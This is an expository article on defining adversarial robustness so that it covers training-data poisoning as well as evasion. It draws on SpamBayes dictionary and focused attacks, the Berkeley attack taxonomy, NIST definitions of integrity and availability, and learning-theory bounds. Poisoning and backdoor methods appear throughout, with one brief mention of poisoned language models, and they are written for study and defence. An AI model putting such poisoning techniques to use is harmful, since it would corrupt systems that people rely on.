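# Defining adversarial robustness by training data as well as test inputs, and its relation to integrity and availability

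## Why a definition based on test inputs alone is incomplete

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone is deliberately trying to make it fail. Most research studies attacks on the inputs to a finished model. For instance, an attacker might change the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the model names the wrong object. But a model learns its behaviour from training examples, and an attacker who can tamper with those examples may not need to search for a weakness in the finished model. Researchers have proposed several ways to include training data in the definition but have not agreed on one. The literature review *A.I. Robustness* (2022) found that robustness is ill-defined and that different branches of machine learning use the word for different things. In *It Is All About Data*,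 Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) note that authors often write "adversarial attack" when they mean only an attack on a finished model's inputs.

### A filter that learns from 1,000 messages

Suppose a company wants a spam filter. Its staff collect and label 1,000 emails, half spam and half good. These labelled emails are the training set, S. A learner is the procedure that turns a training set into a model, which here is the filter. A test input is any email the filter receives after training.

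Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, describe the learner inside SpamBayes, a popular filter of the 2000s. For each word w, it compares how common the word is in spam and in good mail:

$$P(w) = \frac{\text{share of spam containing } w}{\text{share of spam containing } w \;+\; \text{share of good mail containing } w}$$

A word that occurs in 40 of the 500 spam messages and 10 of the 500 good ones scores 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8. The learner moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value, because a few messages provide little evidence. To classify a new message, the filter combines the scores of its most indicative words into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels messages scoring up to 0.15 as good, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure".

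A spammer can attack this system before or after training. In an evasion attack, which happens after training, the spammer changes only the test input, by padding an advert with words that are common in good mail. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) recounts earlier results suggesting that a fairly small number of such words gets about half of the currently blocked spam through. In a poisoning attack, which happens before training, the spammer changes the training set, so the learner builds a different filter from a corrupted set S' instead of S.

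### The standard definition and what it misses

The usual definition of robustness covers evasion only. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses. Write θ for the parameters of the trained model, D for the distribution of ordinary inputs x with their correct labels y, and L for the loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. The quantity to keep small is

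$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' :\, d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

The quantity ρ is the average loss over ordinary messages when the attacker replaces each one with the version within distance ε that produces the highest loss. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change the attacker may make, in whatever measure of distance d the definer has chosen. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, ρ is the share of messages that some permitted change would cause the model to misclassify. When ρ is close to zero, Mądry and colleagues call the model perfectly robust to the attacks in the stated attack model. The definition is still current, and Zhao (2026) restates it as "robust risk" in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

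The training set does not appear in this formula. For given parameters θ, ρ is the same whether honest staff or a spammer supplied the training examples. The formula would apply equally to a filter that a programmer wrote by hand. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that hostile inputs can fool any decision rule, including human judgement, while poisoning affects only rules derived from data.

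A definition based on test inputs alone can miss an attack on the training data. Suppose ε permits changes to five words in the body of a message but not to the sender's address. A spammer sends ten of the 1,000 training messages from one address, and all ten are harmless and labelled good. No spam in the training set comes from that address, so its raw score is 0, the strongest evidence of good mail that the SpamBayes formula can produce. If the learner gives the address enough weight, the company's filter will pass whatever this sender writes. Nelson and colleagues used only attack messages labelled as spam, but they note that attack messages labelled as good could put spam in a user's inbox.

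Suppose ρ would have been 2% without the tampering, and this sender accounts for one in 10,000 ordinary messages. Even if the filter misfiles every message from this sender, ρ rises to at most 2.01%. The company accepts the filter, and the spammer starts sending all their adverts from that address.

A defender of the standard definition has two replies. The first is that D has changed, since the sender's mail is no longer rare, and the definition guarantees nothing about a different distribution. That is correct, but the attacker caused the change. Gilmer and colleagues had already objected to the usual setting for this reason, since it gives the attacker a random draw from the data and allows small edits, while many real attackers can submit whatever they like. The second reply is to enlarge the set of permitted changes until it includes the sender's address. This would reveal the vulnerability,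 but it would also require the filter to block spam whatever address it carries, so the filter could no longer treat a trusted address as a reason to let a doubtful message through. The tester would also have to guess which feature to vary, because the spammer could have used an odd phrase or a file format as the mark instead.

Neither reply addresses retraining. Nelson and colleagues assume that an organisation rebuilds its filter regularly, perhaps weekly, because spam changes. Each rebuild yields a new θ, and last week's ρ does not apply to it. The organisation would like a guarantee about the learner.

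A competent attacker also aims to plant this kind of exception. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants an error on one test input that they know in advance. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes the aim as forcing chosen outputs on selected inputs while leaving other predictions unaffected. Backdoor poisoning plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly describes it as keeping performance on clean data normal. Averaging performance over ordinary inputs is therefore a poor way to detect either attack.

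Defending a model against evasion may also give it some protection against poisoning, but that protection can fail. Adversarial training, the main practical defence against evasion, trains a model on worst-case altered versions of its examples. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) cites a finding that this already gives a degree of protection against poisoning, though it reduces performance. However, *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) showed that slight changes to the training data can stop adversarial training from providing even the test-time robustness it is designed to provide. Zhao (2026) summarises that a defence against one threat need not protect against the other, as adversarial training may make a model more robust around each input and still leave a backdoor in place.

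### Integrity and availability

Computer security has long separated the ways in which an attack can hurt a system, and two of its categories matter here. Integrity is the property that an attacker cannot make the system give wrong outputs. Availability is the property that an attacker cannot stop legitimate users from getting usable outputs. (Secrecy is the usual third, and it is a separate subject.)

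A spam filter's integrity fails when a spammer's advert reaches the inbox. Nelson and colleagues illustrate a failure of availability with a firm that is bidding for a contract and wants to stop the customer from seeing its rivals' bids. The firm sends the customer spam containing the rivals' company names, products and employees, and the customer's staff correctly label these messages as spam. Suppose a rival's name had appeared in five of the 500 good messages and in no spam, giving it a raw spam score of 0. After 20 attack messages, the name appears in 20 of 520 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.79. If the rival's bid contains enough such words, it goes to the spam folder. A check for mislabelled examples would not detect the attack, because every label in the corrupted training set is accurate.

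Nelson and colleagues count missed spam as an integrity violation and blocked good mail as an availability violation, following a wider classification of attacks that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) also use. These categories can overlap, because a good message in the spam folder is also a wrong output. The rigged bid therefore violates both properties as defined above. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by purpose instead. Under its definitions, an integrity violation forces predictions that serve the attacker's objective, and an availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the service, so one attack can still be both.

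A model can have integrity without availability if it may abstain, meaning that it declines to give a prediction or gives one without any guarantee. SpamBayes abstains when it marks a message "unsure". A filter that marked every message unsure would have perfect integrity because it would never file a message wrongly, but Nelson and colleagues point out that it would save its users no time.

### A template with the training set in it

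For comparing proposals it helps to have a common form with the gaps left visible. The following is a device for comparison and has no standing as a definition in the literature. Write A for the learner, so that A(S') is the model it builds from S', and fix a clean training set S and a test input x:

$$\text{for every } S' \text{ within budget of } S \text{ and every } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x:\quad A(S')(x') \text{ is acceptable.}$$

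If the poisoning budget is zero, this is the test-time condition for a single input. If ε is zero, it covers only poisoning. For the company's filter, it might mean that an attacker can't produce a bad result by replacing any ten training messages and changing any five words of the incoming one. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten messages out of 1,000, even before counting what the replacements could say, so testing every possibility is infeasible and a guarantee of this form requires a proof.

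Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) published a condition very close to the template in *FullCert*. They treat training and prediction together as one function of the training set and the test input, and they require every reachable model to give the correct label y on every reachable x'. They note that checking this exactly is infeasible because the problem is already NP-complete for one fixed network. Their method may therefore fail to certify a safe prediction, but it does not certify an unsafe one.

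Anyone who fills in the template has to decide how to measure the budgets. A corruption budget η can limit the share of training examples the attacker may change, with no limit on how much each one changes, or it can limit the size of the change to each example. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* treats both kinds, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) makes the same distinction between bounded and unbounded attacks. Neither kind of budget allows every attack that the other allows. Replacing ten messages with new ones breaks a limit on edit size, while a tiny edit to all 1,000 messages, the kind of attack that Lorenz and colleagues consider, breaks a limit of ten changed messages. The mixed-integer paper also assumes that the attacker cannot reorder the examples, which is a real restriction when a network trains on them batch by batch.

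What the attacker knows is a separate choice. In the same work, the attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters at each step of training. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows much less. This attacker flips training labels to get one chosen test point misclassified, and knows the class of models the victim will pick from but not the training procedure. If the learner is deterministic and the guarantee holds for every S', such differences do not matter, because knowledge only helps the attacker choose among sets that the guarantee already covers. They matter when the learner uses random numbers that the attacker might or might not see, and when the guarantee is an average over test inputs. For example, every incoming message might have some set of ten poison messages that would get it misfiled, while no single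 set would get more than a few messages misfiled. The attacker would then always succeed if it knew the incoming message beforehand, and would nearly always fail otherwise.

Definitions differ on which outputs are "acceptable" even before training data is considered. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful evasion in use. These compare the model's output on x' with, respectively, its output on the original x, the true label of x, and the true label of x'. Suppose company policy makes a message spam exactly when it contains both "prize" and "claim", and the filter applies that rule. Deleting "prize" from a spam message correctly changes the output to "good". Only the comparison with the true label of x' avoids counting this as a successful evasion. Diochnos and colleagues recommend that definition, and they prove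 that for rules of this "both words" type the choice of definition can change the resulting bounds significantly. However, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that true labels for altered inputs are usually unavailable. Mądry and colleagues' formula uses the original label y, which is harmless as long as small changes never alter the true label.

With poisoning, the prediction can also be compared with the output of the model that the learner would have built from the clean set S. Agreement shows that the attack did not change the prediction, but this is little help if the clean model was already wrong. Lorenz and colleagues introduce their goal as a prediction that no attack could alter, but their formula requires the correct label.

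The template also leaves open whether "unsure" is an acceptable output. Xiong and colleagues use "robustness" only for correct predictions under attack, and consider merely detecting a hostile input a weaker achievement. A definition that accepts abstention must also limit how often it happens, or a filter that always returns "unsure" will satisfy it.

### Three ways to depend on training data

Much research studies how training data affect robustness but still defines robustness by test inputs alone. Xiong and colleagues survey 77 such papers and report, for example, that a model needs more training examples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate only. The definition itself can include training data in three ways.

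A definition can cover changes to the training data, as the template does. The company asks what its filter would have done if any ten of the 1,000 messages had been different.

A definition of robustness that includes the training data can use that data to determine which inputs a model must answer. Suppose a filter is trained on 1,000 messages, all in English, and then receives one in Finnish. The training set provides little evidence for classifying it, so a definition might allow the filter to abstain on that message but require an answer for an ordinary English invoice. This matters even if the attacker has not changed the training set.

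A definition can instead use the training data to decide which answers are right. Some staff would call a supplier's weekly newsletter spam and others would not, but if the labels consistently mark newsletters as spam, then they are spam for this filter. Most of machine learning takes this approach without comment. It is harder to accept when the training set includes the ten planted messages, because a filter that lets the spammer's mail through matches the only examples it has of that sender, and so counts as correct.

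No agreed definition combines all three, and simply joining them would not produce one. A definition that covers changes to the training data needs a clean set S to measure those changes against. But if the standard of correctness comes from the data, it can only be based on the set the learner received, which may be S'. Anyone who wants both must specify which set determines what is correct, because the two can imply opposite labels for mail from the spammer's address.

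## The 2006 Berkeley classification of attacks on learning systems

Writers on spam distinguished two kinds of harm before machine-learning researchers had a general scheme for them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) separates type I attacks, meant to get spam delivered, from type II attacks, which turn innocent words into evidence of spam so that the filter blocks good mail. It describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the percentage of messages marked as spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

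In March 2006, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a scheme for classifying attacks on learning systems in general. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) used the example of an intrusion detector, a program that sorts network traffic into normal and hostile. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) restated the scheme as a game and applied it to spam. Later work took much of its vocabulary from these two papers, though the meanings of "integrity" and "availability" have since changed.

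### Influence, violation and specificity

The scheme describes every attack on three axes: influence, security violation and specificity. Influence is what the attacker can manipulate. Causative attacks, also called poisoning, change the training data. Exploratory attacks do not affect training, and include both evasion and probing a trained model for weak points. The security violation is to either integrity or availability. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which require an error on one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, which can succeed with almost any error of the right kind.

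Two options on each axis give eight classes of attack, which the 2010 paper illustrates with spam. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message built from the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur can't distinguish the two messages. If it learns that the harmless one is good, it will tend to let the advert through. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the campaign starts, and it may fail for words such as "Viagra" that are too strongly associated with spam.

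In one example of an exploratory availability attack, a spammer sends a huge campaign with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the victim receives the bounced messages, out-of-office replies and angry complaints. None of these messages is spam, so the filter can classify them all correctly while the inbox becomes unusable. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on the learning component itself, and suspect that an attacker with no control over training has easier ways to deny service.

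### The two games

The 2010 paper models an attack as a game between a defender and an attacker. The causative version runs as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learner, A.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure T for producing training data and a procedure V for producing test data.
3. T yields a distribution of training examples. The training set S' is a random sample from it, and the learner builds the model f = A(S').
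4. V takes S' and f and yields a distribution of test data. The test set E is a random sample from that.
5. The defender pays the total cost of the model's outputs on E:

$$\text{total cost} = \sum_{(x,y)\in E} C\big(x, f(x), y\big)$$

C is the penalty for giving input x the label f(x) when the true label is y. The exploratory game has no T, so the training distribution is fixed and the attacker chooses only V. The standard definition of robustness is close to a special case of this game. If V may only replace each ordinary message with its worst version within ε, and C is the loss, then the expected value of C per message is Mądry and colleagues' ρ.

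In the Berkeley game, the attacker moves after the defender and knows the learner, so they can plan T and V together. They might plant a mark in the training mail and then send adverts that carry it. The 2006 game therefore allows backdoor attacks, although NIST (2025) dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

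The cost function C represents the other two axes. An integrity attack assigns high costs to false negatives, which are harmful inputs that the model accepts, while an availability attack assigns them to false positives, which are harmless inputs that it rejects. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few inputs, and an indiscriminate attack spreads it widely. In a repeated version of the game, both players can use information from earlier rounds and their costs add up across rounds, which more closely resembles a filter that is retrained every week.

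The game is an incomplete definition of robustness. It has no fixed corruption budget, and the attacker's influence may range from full control of some examples to a slight bias in how the data are generated, depending on the setting. It gives a cost for one pair of strategies, whereas the template in the previous section requires an acceptable output for every corrupted training set within budget. It also takes correctness as given, because each test example comes with its true label y. Barreno and colleagues assume that the learner can get true labels for its training data too, for instance from people who sort it by hand. This avoids the question of whether the clean or the corrupted training set determines the right output, but it works only where someone outside the learner already knows the answers.

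### SpamBayes with 1% of its mail under attack

Nelson and colleagues tested the scheme's availability attacks on the spam filter SpamBayes in 2008. They used a public collection of 92,189 emails, 52,790 of them spam. In the main experiment, they trained the filter on about 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and measured its errors on messages held back from training. The attacker could write the body of an attack message but had little control over its header, and the filter's owner always labelled the message as spam.

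The dictionary attack fills each message with as many words as possible, so that training raises the spam score of all of them. One version used the 98,568 words in the Aspell English dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, including slang and misspellings. A third simulated the ideal attack, a message containing every word that could occur. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of good mail.

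The 2010 paper gives a fuller breakdown for smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% contamination, or about ten attack messages:

| Attack | Good mail labelled good | Good mail labelled unsure | Good mail labelled spam | Spam labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
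| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The attacked filters caught more spam than the clean filter because nearly every word now counted against a message. Without an attack, 2.6% of spam passed as good mail, compared with none under any of the three dictionary attacks.

The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack messages are very long. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on corruption measured in words would have ruled it out. Attackers with less freedom need a much larger share of the examples. In *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) cite an attack that only flips training labels. To degrade a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, it had to flip about 40% of the labels at random, or about 30% if it started with the examples that the model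 classified most confidently.

The focused attack, in which a bidder tries to get a rival's message blocked, needs some knowledge of that message. When Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 and let the attacker guess 30% of the target's words, the label changed for 60% of targets. In the 2010 tests, with 1% contamination and half the words guessed, the filter classified 71% of targets as "unsure", 23% as spam and only 5.8% as good mail.

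Both papers test a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. For each new message, the defender trains one filter with it and one without it, compares them on mail whose labels are known, and discards the message if it does noticeable damage. In the 2010 tests this removed every dictionary message, and the filter labelled 95% of good mail correctly, compared with 97% for a filter with neither attack nor defence. The defence did much worse against the focused attack, whose damage falls on one future message that may look nothing like the mail used for checking. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target message, the defence removed only 25% of the attack messages, and 66% of targets still went to spam. The defence also made training about a hundred times slower in these experiments.

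Since then, according to NIST, researchers have built availability attacks on linear regression, neural networks and models that many parties train jointly. They have also made screening training data more efficient. NIST considers indiscriminate poisoning usually detectable, because it shows up in ordinary accuracy measures, and describes targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against. The 2008 results had already suggested this difference.

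### How the two words moved

| Source | Integrity fails when | Availability fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | the model classes hostile inputs as normal | errors of both kinds are so frequent that the system is effectively unusable |
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | harmful inputs get through | the attack denies service, usually because the model rejects harmless inputs |
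| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | the attacker induces outputs or behaviour of their choosing | the attacker prevents access to meaningful outputs or to features of the system |
| NIST, 2025 | the system misperforms and its outputs serve the attacker's objective | other users lose timely and reliable access |

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues described availability attacks as a broader class than integrity attacks, because they cause both false positives and false negatives. By 2008 the Berkeley group defined them as attacks that make a filter block legitimate mail. This narrower definition fits the dictionary attack much better, because the attack makes a filter unusable without letting any extra spam through.

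Papernot and colleagues classify poisoning that merely lowers a model's accuracy as an attack on integrity, while NIST classifies it as an attack on availability. They disagree in the same way about an attack by Perdisci and colleagues on Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise computer worms from their network traffic. The attack used misleading traffic to make Polygraph produce signatures that didn't match what the copies of a worm have in common. Barreno and colleagues classify a similar attack on Polygraph as a violation of integrity because worms get past the filter.

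NIST's account of industrial control systems departs further from Berkeley usage. It describes an attacker who poisons a detector during retraining so that it later misses real attacks on the plant. The 2010 scheme treats a missed attack as the standard case of an integrity violation, yet NIST describes this example under availability poisoning. This seems to be because NIST classifies poisoning largely by scope. Availability poisoning typically degrades a model on all inputs, while targeted and backdoor poisoning violate integrity on a few. The Berkeley scheme made scope a separate axis, so an attack on availability could also be targeted. The focused attack on a rival's bid is an example, but under NIST's glossary it would be targeted poisoning and therefore an integrity violation.

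Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, gives a shorter and even looser definition in a presentation, where an integrity violation is anything that causes incorrect model output. By this definition, every attack in the SpamBayes table violates integrity. As of December 2026, the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues was the latest that NIST listed, and a correction to one page was pending.

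### Five uses of "availability"

In the broadest sense, a loss of availability means a general loss of accuracy. A model that sorts photographs of animals may still answer every query at once but be too unreliable to be worth using. Most of the poisoning research that NIST classifies under availability concerns this kind of loss.

Others use "availability" for the blocking of legitimate inputs, as the Berkeley group did from 2008. A clear example from the 2010 paper is Chung and Mok's attack on Autograph, a system that learned rules for blocking worms. The attacker's machine first scans the network so that Autograph classifies it as infected. It then sends traffic resembling legitimate requests to a chosen service, and Autograph learns to block those requests. Overall accuracy might hardly change if the service handles little of the traffic, but its users lose access.

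Refusals to classify are harder to assign to integrity or availability. The two Berkeley papers differ on SpamBayes's "unsure" label. Nelson and colleagues regard a good message marked "unsure" as nearly as bad for the user as one marked spam. The 2010 paper groups "unsure" messages with delivered mail for its general analysis, because users do see them, and leaves classifiers with more than two labels to future work. The choice affects how a defence is judged. Nelson and colleagues tried resetting the filter's thresholds after each round of training, so that a general rise in spam scores would do no harm. Good mail then never went to spam, even under attack, but with 1% contamination almost all spam was marked "unsure". This defence succeeds if only wrong labels count, but the user still has to sort the spam by hand. The same issue arises when poisoning makes a language model produce degenerate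 text.

A system can also give correct answers too slowly or while using too much energy. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2010 that some spam filters take much longer to process images than text, so an attacker could delay everyone's mail by sending many images. NIST calls such attacks energy-latency attacks. They cancel the savings from hardware and model optimisations, and the attacker only needs to be able to submit queries. Sponge poisoning has the same effect through training. Some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so the attacker corrupts training to leave fewer zeros in the model's internal values. The model's labels can stay as accurate as before. These attacks would count as harm under ρ or the template only if an "acceptable" output had to arrive within a set time or energy limit.

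Finally, "availability" can refer to the training data. Unlearnable examples are data that someone has altered slightly so that a model trained on them performs poorly on unaltered data. That person may be the data's owner, such as a photographer who wants to publish pictures without helping anyone train on them. One method adds a faint pattern to each picture, with a different pattern for each label. A model can then fit the training pictures by relying on the patterns, so it learns little about their content and fails on ordinary pictures, which lack the patterns. Whether this works depends on the learner. SpamBayes scores each word separately, so adding a code word to every spam message wouldn't stop it from learning about the other words. The technique resembles the clean-label availability attacks in NIST's taxonomy, which add noise to training examples without changing their labels.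 But the loss falls on the model's builder, and defining availability as users' access to outputs covers that loss only indirectly.

### Whether integrity and availability are separate

A spam filter can lose integrity or availability without losing the other. The dictionary attacks ruined the delivery of good mail while the share of spam getting through fell to zero. The shuffled watch advert lets one spam campaign through and may leave other mail almost untouched. Under the 2010 definitions, the distinction corresponds to two error rates that a tester can measure separately.

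The Berkeley rule, however, depends on knowing which label denies access. Papernot and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where an attack that induces false positives undermines the integrity of authentication because a false match admits an impostor. In a spam filter, a false positive blocks a good message and harms availability. The effect of a false positive therefore depends on what the surrounding system does with the model's output. A classifier of cats and dogs has no harmful class, so the rule cannot classify attacks on it. Papernot and colleagues conclude that availability is "ill defined for a model in isolation" and makes sense only for the whole system, whereas integrity applies to both the model and the system.

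They also regard the two kinds of attack as closely related in goal and method. In one of their examples, an attacker uses an image to make a self-driving car stop at once, which blocks a highway. The attacker chooses the model's output, and the result is denial of service. Nelson and colleagues describe the reverse order, in which a spammer ruins a filter with a dictionary attack, the user switches it off, and the spam gets through.

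The mathematics of poisoning often doesn't distinguish them either. Kearns and Li proved that an attacker with free control over a share η of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from reaching an error rate of r if

$$\eta \ge \frac{r}{1+r}$$

For an error rate of 10%, that is about 9% of the examples. The theorem counts errors in both directions equally. Barreno and colleagues list the theorem under both integrity and availability, as targeted and as indiscriminate, while Papernot and colleagues list it only under integrity.

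Papernot and colleagues are right about models that must always answer. If such a model answers promptly, its only failures are wrong labels, and calling some of them "availability" failures is a judgement about who they harm. That judgement is still worth making, because a company may tolerate ten adverts getting through its spam filter more easily than losing one contract to it. Integrity and availability are easier to separate when a system can run late or refuse to answer, as the filter that marks everything "unsure" does.

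### Robustness as the share of utility kept

If the importance of an error depends on the system, a definition can leave that choice to the user. The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017), a short report held by the US Defense Technical Information Center, does this. The institute is part of Carnegie Mellon University. For an algorithm A, data X and a manipulation M of that data, the report defines

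$$\text{Robustness}(A, X, M) = \frac{U(A, M(X))}{U(A, X)}$$

The user supplies the utility function U, which might measure accuracy, reliability, risk or a mixture of these. M may change training data, test data or both, so the same formula covers poisoning and evasion. A score of 1 means that the attack did not reduce the user's utility.

The report contains no experiments, but the SpamBayes figures show how much robustness depends on the choice of U. Under the Usenet attack, the share of good mail labelled good falls from 97% to 47%, so using that share as utility gives a robustness of 0.48. The share of spam caught rises from 80% to 99%, which gives 1.24. If half of all mail is spam, the share of all messages labelled correctly falls from 88.5% to 73%, which gives 0.82. Choosing which of these numbers to report means deciding how to weigh integrity against availability. The ratio also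 doesn't show how well the filter worked before the attack, so a filter that delivers 10% of good mail with or without an attack scores 1.

The Software Engineering Institute also works out when a defence is worth having. Let q be the probability of an attack. The cost of the defence is the utility it loses when there is no attack, and its benefit is the utility it saves when there is one. The defence pays if

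$$\text{benefit} > \frac{1-q}{q}\times\text{cost}$$

The Reject On Negative Impact defence lowers the share of good mail labelled good by 2 points when there is no attack, and raises it by 48 points, from 47% to 95%, under the Usenet attack. It therefore raises the expected share whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 4%, though it takes extra computing time.

This calculation treats the attack as a fixed risk, but an attacker who learns about the defence can switch to the focused attack, against which the defence is much less effective. The report suggests searching for new manipulations that lower the score, but it proposes comparing algorithms by their average over a list of manipulations, weighted if necessary by how likely each one is. A good average offers little protection against an attacker who can choose the worst manipulation on the list, or one that isn't on it.

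## Learning when the attacker knows the test input

Learning theorists have studied corrupted training data since the 1980s. Unlike the Berkeley game, their definitions set a fixed limit on how much data the attacker can corrupt and require a guarantee against every attack within that limit. In the older definitions, the attacker wants to raise the model's overall error. In newer ones, the attacker sees the test input before choosing what to corrupt, and can do much more damage with the same amount of corruption.

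### Attackers who raise overall error

In both the malicious noise and nasty noise models, the attacker corrupts training examples without knowing the test inputs. Valiant proposed malicious noise in 1985. As each training example arrives, the attacker has a chance η of being allowed to replace it with anything. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, gave this attacker unlimited computing power and a view of everything the learner has computed so far. In 2002, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise, whose stronger attacker inspects all the clean examples and then picks which ones to replace. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) notes that a malicious attacker can only inject examples when permitted.

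Suppose the company from the first section has 1,000 training messages and the attacker controls 1% of them. About 2% of the company's mail is supplier newsletters, and company policy is either that all newsletters are spam or that none are. The training set has 20 newsletters, all with the same label, and a nasty attacker relabels ten. The learner then sees ten newsletters with each label under either policy. Any fixed choice of label for newsletters is wrong under one of the two policies, where it misfiles about 2% of all mail.

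*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general limits for deterministic prediction rules. The best achievable error is 2η under nasty noise and η/(1−η) under malicious noise, or 2% and about 1.01% in this example. The malicious attacker does less harm because they can't target the newsletters, so they can balance the evidence only for a kind of mail about half as common. Randomized rules can beat these limits, since a learner that tossed a coin for each newsletter would misfile only half of them.

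The malicious limit is the Kearns and Li threshold from the previous section, solved for the error rate. Coming close to it takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner aiming for error r needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{r}{\Delta^2}+\frac{d}{\Delta}$$

examples, where Δ is the gap between the attacker's share and the threshold r/(1+r). The number d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, take ten words and consider every filter that marks a message as spam if it contains a word from some chosen subset of the ten. There are 1,024 such filters. Ten messages that each contain a different one of the words can receive any combination of labels, so d = 10. If the company wants 1% error and the attacker controls 0.98% of the data, the formula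 gives about 1.1 million examples, ignoring constants.

Blanc and colleagues note that, with enough data, a learner can reach an error of order η regardless of d, for any learnable class and under either kind of noise. It does this by searching the whole class for the classifier that agrees with the most training examples, though this search is usually too slow to run. SpamBayes did far worse under the dictionary attacks, but the results are only roughly comparable, because the theory assumes that the class contains a perfect classifier, which was not guaranteed for SpamBayes.

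Blanc and colleagues therefore ask whether the nasty attacker's extra knowledge matters to learners that run in a reasonable time. It hardly matters if a learner has to work for every distribution of inputs, because a fast learner with error r against malicious noise can be converted into one with error of about r(1−η) + η against nasty noise at the same noise rate η. If the learner only has to work for one distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, which much of cryptography relies on). Fast learners can then handle some tasks against a malicious attacker, but a nasty attacker with a thousandth of the budget can keep every fast learner below 51% accuracy on the same tasks.

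Nasty noise also undermines the common practice of training several models and keeping the one that does best on examples set aside for the comparison. An attacker who sees all the data can make the models depend on those examples, so the comparison is no longer fair. Blanc and colleagues found a more delicate procedure that works. Targeted poisoning creates a similar dependence between the training set and the test input.

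### The targeted-poisoning game

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, set out the game in five steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of labelled examples.
2. A training set S of n examples and a target example (x, y) come independently from D.
3. The attacker sees both S and the target, and changes up to a share η of S to produce S'.
4. The learner receives S' and builds the model A(S').
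5. The learner wins if A(S')(x) = y.

The attacker knows the test input x but cannot alter it. The game therefore covers a spammer who writes an advert and then poisons the filter to accept it. It doesn't cover one who also rewords the advert to suit the finished filter, or who adds a trigger to it. In the template from the first section, the perturbation radius ε is zero and only the correct label is acceptable. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, measure a deterministic learner by its adversarial risk:

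$$\Pr_{S,\,(x,y)}\big[\text{some } S' \text{ within budget of } S \text{ gives } A(S')(x)\neq y\big]$$

This is the probability that the template's condition fails for a random training set and a random test input.

Ordinary learning theory assumes that the test input is independent of the training set. If a finished filter errs on 0.1% of mail, a message that arrives afterwards has a 0.1% chance of being misfiled. In the targeted game the attacker builds S' around x, so the filter depends on x too. It may still err on only 0.1% of mail, but the target is in that 0.1%. Two formulas show the change, with 1[·] equal to 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise:

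$$\text{untargeted: } \mathbb{E}_S \max_{S'} \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[A(S')(x)\neq y\big] \qquad \text{targeted: } \mathbb{E}_S\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{S'} \mathbf{1}\big[A(S')(x)\neq y\big]$$

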